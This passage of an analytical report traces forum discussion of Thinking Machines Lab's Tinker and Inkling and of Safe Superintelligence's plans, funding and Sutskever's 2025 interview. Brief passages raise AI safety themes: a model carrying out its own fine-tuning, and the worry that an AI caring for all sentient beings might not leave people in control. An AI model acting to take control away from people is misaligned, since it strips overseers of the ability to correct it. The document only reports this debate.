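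Earlier services of this kind, including OpenAI's, let customers send in their own data, but the provider chose the training method. Tinker gives customers smaller operations that they can combine into nearly any common training method, while Thinking Machines runs the hardware. To keep costs down, Tinker uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. Many customers can then share one copy of the model, and the service can process their requests together. This only helps if LoRA works about as well as retraining the whole model. Thinking Machines had recently published a post arguing that it does for many common purposes.

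Redwood expected Tinker to make it substantially easier to experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Redwood suspected that more safety papers would now use reinforcement learning on large models. It was more interested in Tinker's design, because AI companies could adopt something similar internally to let human or AI researchers train models without giving them access to weights they might steal.

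That is praise for an idea more than for the company, since the "good news" of the title was that somebody had shown such a service could work. Redwood disclosed that Thinking Machines had given it early access in exchange for bug reports and permission to mention Redwood in the launch announcement. It added that it had no strong opinion on whether the product was good or bad for the world overall. Redwood's reticence makes sense, because a tool that makes training easier for safety researchers also makes it easier for everyone else.

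Most of the LessWrong discussion was about Tinker not letting users look inside a model while it ran. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, need that access. One commenter thought a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models would become possible if users could record and alter a model's internal signals at even a single layer. Another pointed to an academic service that already allowed something like this.

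Others raised practical problems. A million recordings from a large model take up about 20 gigabytes, and some common methods use 500 million or more, which would take up about 10 terabytes or more. The provider would probably not want to hand over so much data about its model, so users would have to analyse it on the provider's machines. Letting them run their own code there would make the service harder to secure.

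Only one commenter discussed the company's larger aim. Their first thought had been that Tinker could help prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, because a business that could easily train a model on its own data would rely less on the leading labs' general-purpose models. They had considered a similar path for their own startup. Thinking Machines had made much the same argument about power on its website in February. The argument has limits, because Tinker's users still depended on Thinking Machines' computers and on openly released models that other organisations had paid to train.

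When the company made something that bore directly on safety research, people on LessWrong discussed it in detail, so their earlier quiet was probably not due to dislike or disdain for Murati.

### Departures and an open model in 2026

By mid-2025 the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several important employees, including the co-founders Zoph and Metz, left for OpenAI within about a week in January 2026. The LessWrong posts on Schulman and Tinker were written before the departures, so they don't show how readers there reacted. The departures are relevant to the earlier worry that a researcher leaving SSI could take its methods to a competitor. That danger is greatest for a secretive company, so Thinking Machines had less to lose to the extent that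 it published its work.

In June 2026 Murati made her first public appearance in 18 months. According to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026), she argued that AI had too few structural checks and previewed what the company calls interaction models, which it built to work with people interactively.

The following month the company released Inkling, its first open-weights model, trained from scratch. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), describes the company's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment", so the focus on collaboration that Mowshowitz had doubted has survived so far. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommended it as a base for customisation through Tinker. As a demonstration, the staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use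 the letter "e", and it wrote the training job, ran it and tested the result. Although the goal was a word game, a model carrying out its own further training is a small example of the automated AI research that worries many people on LessWrong.

Mowshowitz had liked only one thing about the safety promises, that they did not extend to weights, and the release undoes it. In the same newsletter he had pointed out that users can easily remove a developer's safeguards from an open model, and had written that OpenAI would make a very serious mistake by releasing an open model of the o3-mini class. These comments don't establish what he thinks of Inkling, which was well behind the best models when it came out and so added less to what a malicious user could already do.

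The company has kept its promises about openness unevenly. It has published research, open-source code for Tinker and now a large model, Inkling. But the programmer Simon Willison, in *Inkling*, found the model card, which describes the model and its testing, much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and the documentation of the training data almost empty. The company had promised to share datasets that would help alignment researchers, which need not include its training data. Still, it had also complained in 2025 that knowledge of how to train these systems was concentrated in a few labs, and a fuller account of Inkling's training data would have helped spread that knowledge.

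Investors still seem interested. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating a funding round of $1 billion or more, which would value it at no less than $40 billion, not counting the new money.

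## Later views of Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 to 2026

For more than a year after SSI launched, readers of the two forums had little to discuss about it except its money and its staff. It raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product or revenue, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 recounted in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Mowshowitz still took the company seriously, and in 2025 he discussed it on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?* as one of the "live players", alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

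When Gross left in June 2025, Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever later said that Meta had offered to buy SSI, that he had refused, and that Gross "in some sense said yes". Nobody else from SSI went to Meta. After Sutskever reversed himself at OpenAI, critics in 2024 doubted that he could resist commercial pressure. His refusal counts in his favour, but refusing was fairly easy, since investors had just multiplied SSI's valuation by six and he had no need to sell.

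SSI formed a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 27 July 2026. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and is supposed to increase SSI's computing power tenfold within 12 months. Nvidia also invested in SSI. The companies did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The same article reported that 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer.

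The Nvidia deal partly answers the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who wondered in 2024 how SSI would get enough chips. It also fits Transformer's guess that Sutskever was betting on building AGI for around $10 billion. The data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion raised before the deal, so SSI may now have raised about $12 billion. That total only indicates what SSI can afford, since nobody outside the company knows how much its approach needs.

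Nvidia's staff saw some of SSI's secret research before investing. A LessWrong commenter had wanted independent experts to review SSI's plans. This was a kind of outside review, but Nvidia was deciding whether to invest and stood to supply SSI's chips. Neither company published any finding about safety.

### What Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel

Sutskever gave his fullest public account of SSI's plans in an interview that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025. Much of it was about why AI models are so much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after only 100 hours. He thought current methods would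 "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. SSI was testing ideas about generalisation that he would not describe.

He suggested that alignment might be difficult for the same reason. An AI has to learn human values and then act on them, and both abilities are fragile if what it learned in training fails in new situations. He asked what would happen if generalisation were much better, and said that nobody could answer yet. If he is right, one discovery could make AI both easier to align and far more capable. It would then be hard to keep safety "ahead" of capabilities, as SSI had promised in 2024, because the same discovery would advance both. Alignment could also still fail, because a system that understood human values perfectly might pursue other goals.

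Sutskever wanted AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier to build than AI that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. He compared this to human empathy for animals, which he attributed to people modelling others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI with this aim might not leave people in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion, but wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he did not know how to do it. He said that a powerful enough system that pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly might produce results people would not like.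 The analogy with animals is not very comforting, since people who feel for animals also eat them, and Sutskever allowed that human empathy for animals might not be strong enough.

Patel then asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, and Sutskever said "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race", but gave two reasons he might change course. The first, a practical one, was that superintelligence might take a long time. The second was that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. He said an essay about future AI cannot have the same effect, and that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful it will be. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said this might affect SSI's plans.

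Sutskever now said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He imagined something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. This is quite different from the finished product that the 2024 announcement seemed to promise.

His second reason also conflicts with the best argument people had made for SSI in 2024, that releasing no products would avoid speeding up the AI race. Sutskever expected visible progress to make companies "much more paranoid" about safety, make governments want to act, and lead fierce rivals to cooperate, as he said OpenAI and Anthropic had started to do. Visible progress could plausibly both speed up the race and encourage caution. ChatGPT arguably did both, since it drew billions into the field and made politicians pay attention. The important question is which effect is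 larger, and Sutskever did not try to estimate that.

### Replies to the interview

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed Sutskever's technical views. The writer of the first, which appeared on the day of the interview, welcomed Sutskever's claim that making models 100 times larger would not transform them, and took it as evidence against AGI arriving soon through scale alone. But the writer found much of Sutskever's theorising simplistic. Sutskever had described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, and had speculated that emotions guide human decisions in a way AI lacks. The writer doubted that the damage had affected only emotion, and objected to treating emotions as simple.

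The same writer called SSI's secrecy "a bit lame", because a company can discuss ideas in general terms without giving away enough to copy. The writer guessed that SSI had no great ideas that OpenAI and DeepMind lacked, and that secrecy conveniently hid this. Two earlier startups devoted to fundamental AI research, Vicarious and Numenta, had not turned their research into successful products, and DeepMind had taken about ten years to produce a model of major practical use. This comparison usefully judges SSI against other research companies instead of by its founder's reputation, but it covers only three companies, and DeepMind did eventually succeed.

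The second post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, complained that Sutskever admitted nobody knows how to build the systems he was discussing, yet mostly talked as if someone certainly would, and soon. The writer thought such interviews always spend too little time on how AGI will be built and too much on what life with it will be like. This is a fair description of the interview, but someone can reasonably expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution, and Sutskever had given a range of 15 years. His own doubts about current methods look weaker now. In July 2026 a LessWrong commenter cited Anthropic's Mythos as a model already getting the world used to very powerful AI.

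Mowshowitz joked about SSI's business plan in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever had told Patel that SSI would focus on research and that the way to make money would reveal itself. Mowshowitz replied, borrowing from the financial columnist Matt Levine, that an AI company full of talented researchers makes money by having people give it money. He told Sutskever that without a product "you're safe," but warned that once SSI had one, investors would judge the product and its revenue.

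The safety discussion was smaller and friendlier. A LessWrong user had complained that people use "alignment" both for building a superintelligence that works out what is ethical and acts on it, and for building one that does what people want. The user thought almost nobody was working on the first. Someone replied that Sutskever was, citing his remarks about sentient life. The user was glad Sutskever was thinking about more than humans, but read his remarks as a prediction of how an aligned AI would behave, which did not necessarily mean SSI was trying to build one that way.

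The transcript supports the reply, but only slightly. Sutskever said SSI was striving for AI that is aligned and cares for sentient life, or for people, or is democratic, or "some combination thereof", which covers both projects. The person who replied also acknowledged that the evidence was indirect, and hoped SSI would find a way to publish any work that might help keep humanity safe. They were unsure that SSI could compete, because 5 to 20 years seemed slow by then.

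### The LessWrong thread on the Nvidia deal

The person who posted the Nvidia announcement was surprised that SSI had shown Nvidia its research, and wondered whether a product was coming after all. Another commenter argued that neither of Sutskever's reasons for releasing something early still applied. They said that timelines were not long, since the big labs were confident that AGI was less than five years away, and that other companies' models were already preparing the public. They therefore thought SSI would probably release nothing for a while and then "just come out with ASI randomly", with some involvement by the US government.

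The first half of this argument relies on the big labs' timelines, but Sutskever had said he thought their methods would stall. The second half is stronger, but it overlooks that SSI would learn little about the safety of a system built on a different method by watching other companies' models fail. The commenter remembered Sutskever as also wanting feedback on how safe his system was. In the interview it was mainly Patel who made that point, observing that aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable because people used them and fixed the failures.

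A third commenter predicted that SSI would release a disappointing product, "neither superintelligent nor safe", mainly to stay relevant. They added that Sutskever was no better than Altman, Amodei, Musk or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, since running an AI company is morally compromising and trying to build superintelligence is "very evil". The commenter asked why the comment's agreement score had fallen to −14. The score doesn't show which claim readers disagreed with, but the commenter suspected it was the moral one, and still thought it very likely that SSI's product would be weaker than the big labs'.

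One reader, who had not voted, offered several possible reasons. Sutskever and Hassabis, unlike Altman and Musk, had been extremely successful researchers before they ran companies, so it was probably a mistake to assume that Sutskever knew no more than Altman about making AI smarter or safer. The reader was unsure where to put Amodei, who had also led research at OpenAI. The reader added that building a superintelligence was not obviously evil, because someone who could do it safely might do enormous good, and someone who was only more likely than their rivals to do it safely might still improve the odds.

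The reader also doubted that a weak product would make SSI more relevant. By their account, the usual view was that SSI would most likely never produce anything useful, but that if it did, it could be a very big deal. A disappointing release would end that hope. Mowshowitz's joke made the same point. If the argument is right, SSI has a reason to stay quiet whether or not its research is going well.

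Sutskever's career shows his competence more than his judgment. Most of the 2024 doubts were about whether he would stay honest and firm under pressure, and being a great researcher is little evidence of that. His skill as a researcher also makes him dangerous if he is wrong about safety.

Another commenter objected to comparing chief executives at all. They wrote that many people on the site think humanity is very unlikely to survive unless every AI lab, including SSI, closes and its staff are barred from continuing elsewhere until people know how to proceed safely. Learning how would probably take at least a few decades, they wrote, and huge amounts of computing power would hardly help. They thought somebody should regularly contradict the idea that it matters which lab to put hope in, because readers absorb an assumption if they see it often enough.

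The previous reader replied that this did not answer the question of why people had disliked a particular comment. Even if every chief executive were evil and stupid, some could be worse than others. The reader did not put hope in any of them either, and asked what a person would do differently if they put their hope in Sutskever instead of Amodei. Most people may do nothing differently, but someone choosing between job offers from SSI and Anthropic would have to compare them, and someone who wanted every lab closed would refuse both.

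The request most directly about safety came from a commenter who hoped SSI would share its alignment strategy before releasing a superintelligence. They remembered Sutskever having some ideas about scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise systems too capable for them to check unaided) but had not found them very promising. They assumed SSI was doing more than training some new, very efficient kind of AI with the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer.

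Someone answered that if SSI had no such new design, Sutskever should be arrested for fraud, and if it did, the company was making the world less safe. The fraud claim is unfair. Sutskever had told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they worked, and failed research is not fraud. The commenter then asked how to get the design leaked to Anthropic, or at least to OpenAI or DeepMind, for thorough analysis. In 2024, by contrast, a commenter had wanted SSI to guard its secrets even from governments.

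### Anthropic as a precedent

Anthropic was the obvious precedent for SSI in 2024. By 2026 it had become a leading lab, but nobody in the Nvidia thread used its rise to argue for or against founding a new one. One person listed Amodei among the compromised chief executives. Another cited Mythos as a reason SSI need not release anything. The commenter who wanted a leak named Anthropic first among the companies to receive it, which implies some trust in Anthropic but supports strengthening an existing lab more than starting another.

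Anthropic's example could support either side. A LessWrong commenter had asked in 2024 how a smaller team with a later start could expect to overtake the leaders, and Anthropic started late and caught up. But it did so by selling products and releasing frontier models, as the Claude 3 dispute had already shown. In late 2025 Mowshowitz noted in *AI #141* that Anthropic planned to lose only $6 billion before turning a profit, while OpenAI planned to lose more than $100 billion. SSI has no comparable business, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence that SSI's plan can work. People who object to any new competitor feared this kind of success in 2024.

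### The expected launch and the position in December 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch its first model that month. The forecasting company FutureSearch treated this as significant news but gave only an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. FutureSearch presumably meant a model or research, since SSI had announced the Nvidia deal days earlier. It gave a 42% chance that nothing would appear by the end of 2028, but rated SSI the most credible challenger to the leading companies among the new billion-dollar labs founded by their former researchers.

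On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it. 机器之心 thought the clues pointed to SSI, partly because his firm had invested in SSI, but the firm has invested in many AI companies. The next day Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported unattributed estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If the estimates are right, the investors whose money let SSI do without customers are now putting it under the kind of pressure it was supposed to avoid.

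As of early December 2026, searches turn up no report that SSI has released a model or published any safety research, and no discussion of the August rumours on either forum. The searches could have missed something, such as a private test with a few customers. The most hopeful LessWrong commenter of 2024 had imagined SSI taking investors' money and spending years on alignment alone. Two and a half years without a product is equally consistent with that and with secret work on capabilities, and SSI has published nothing that would help an outsider tell which it is.
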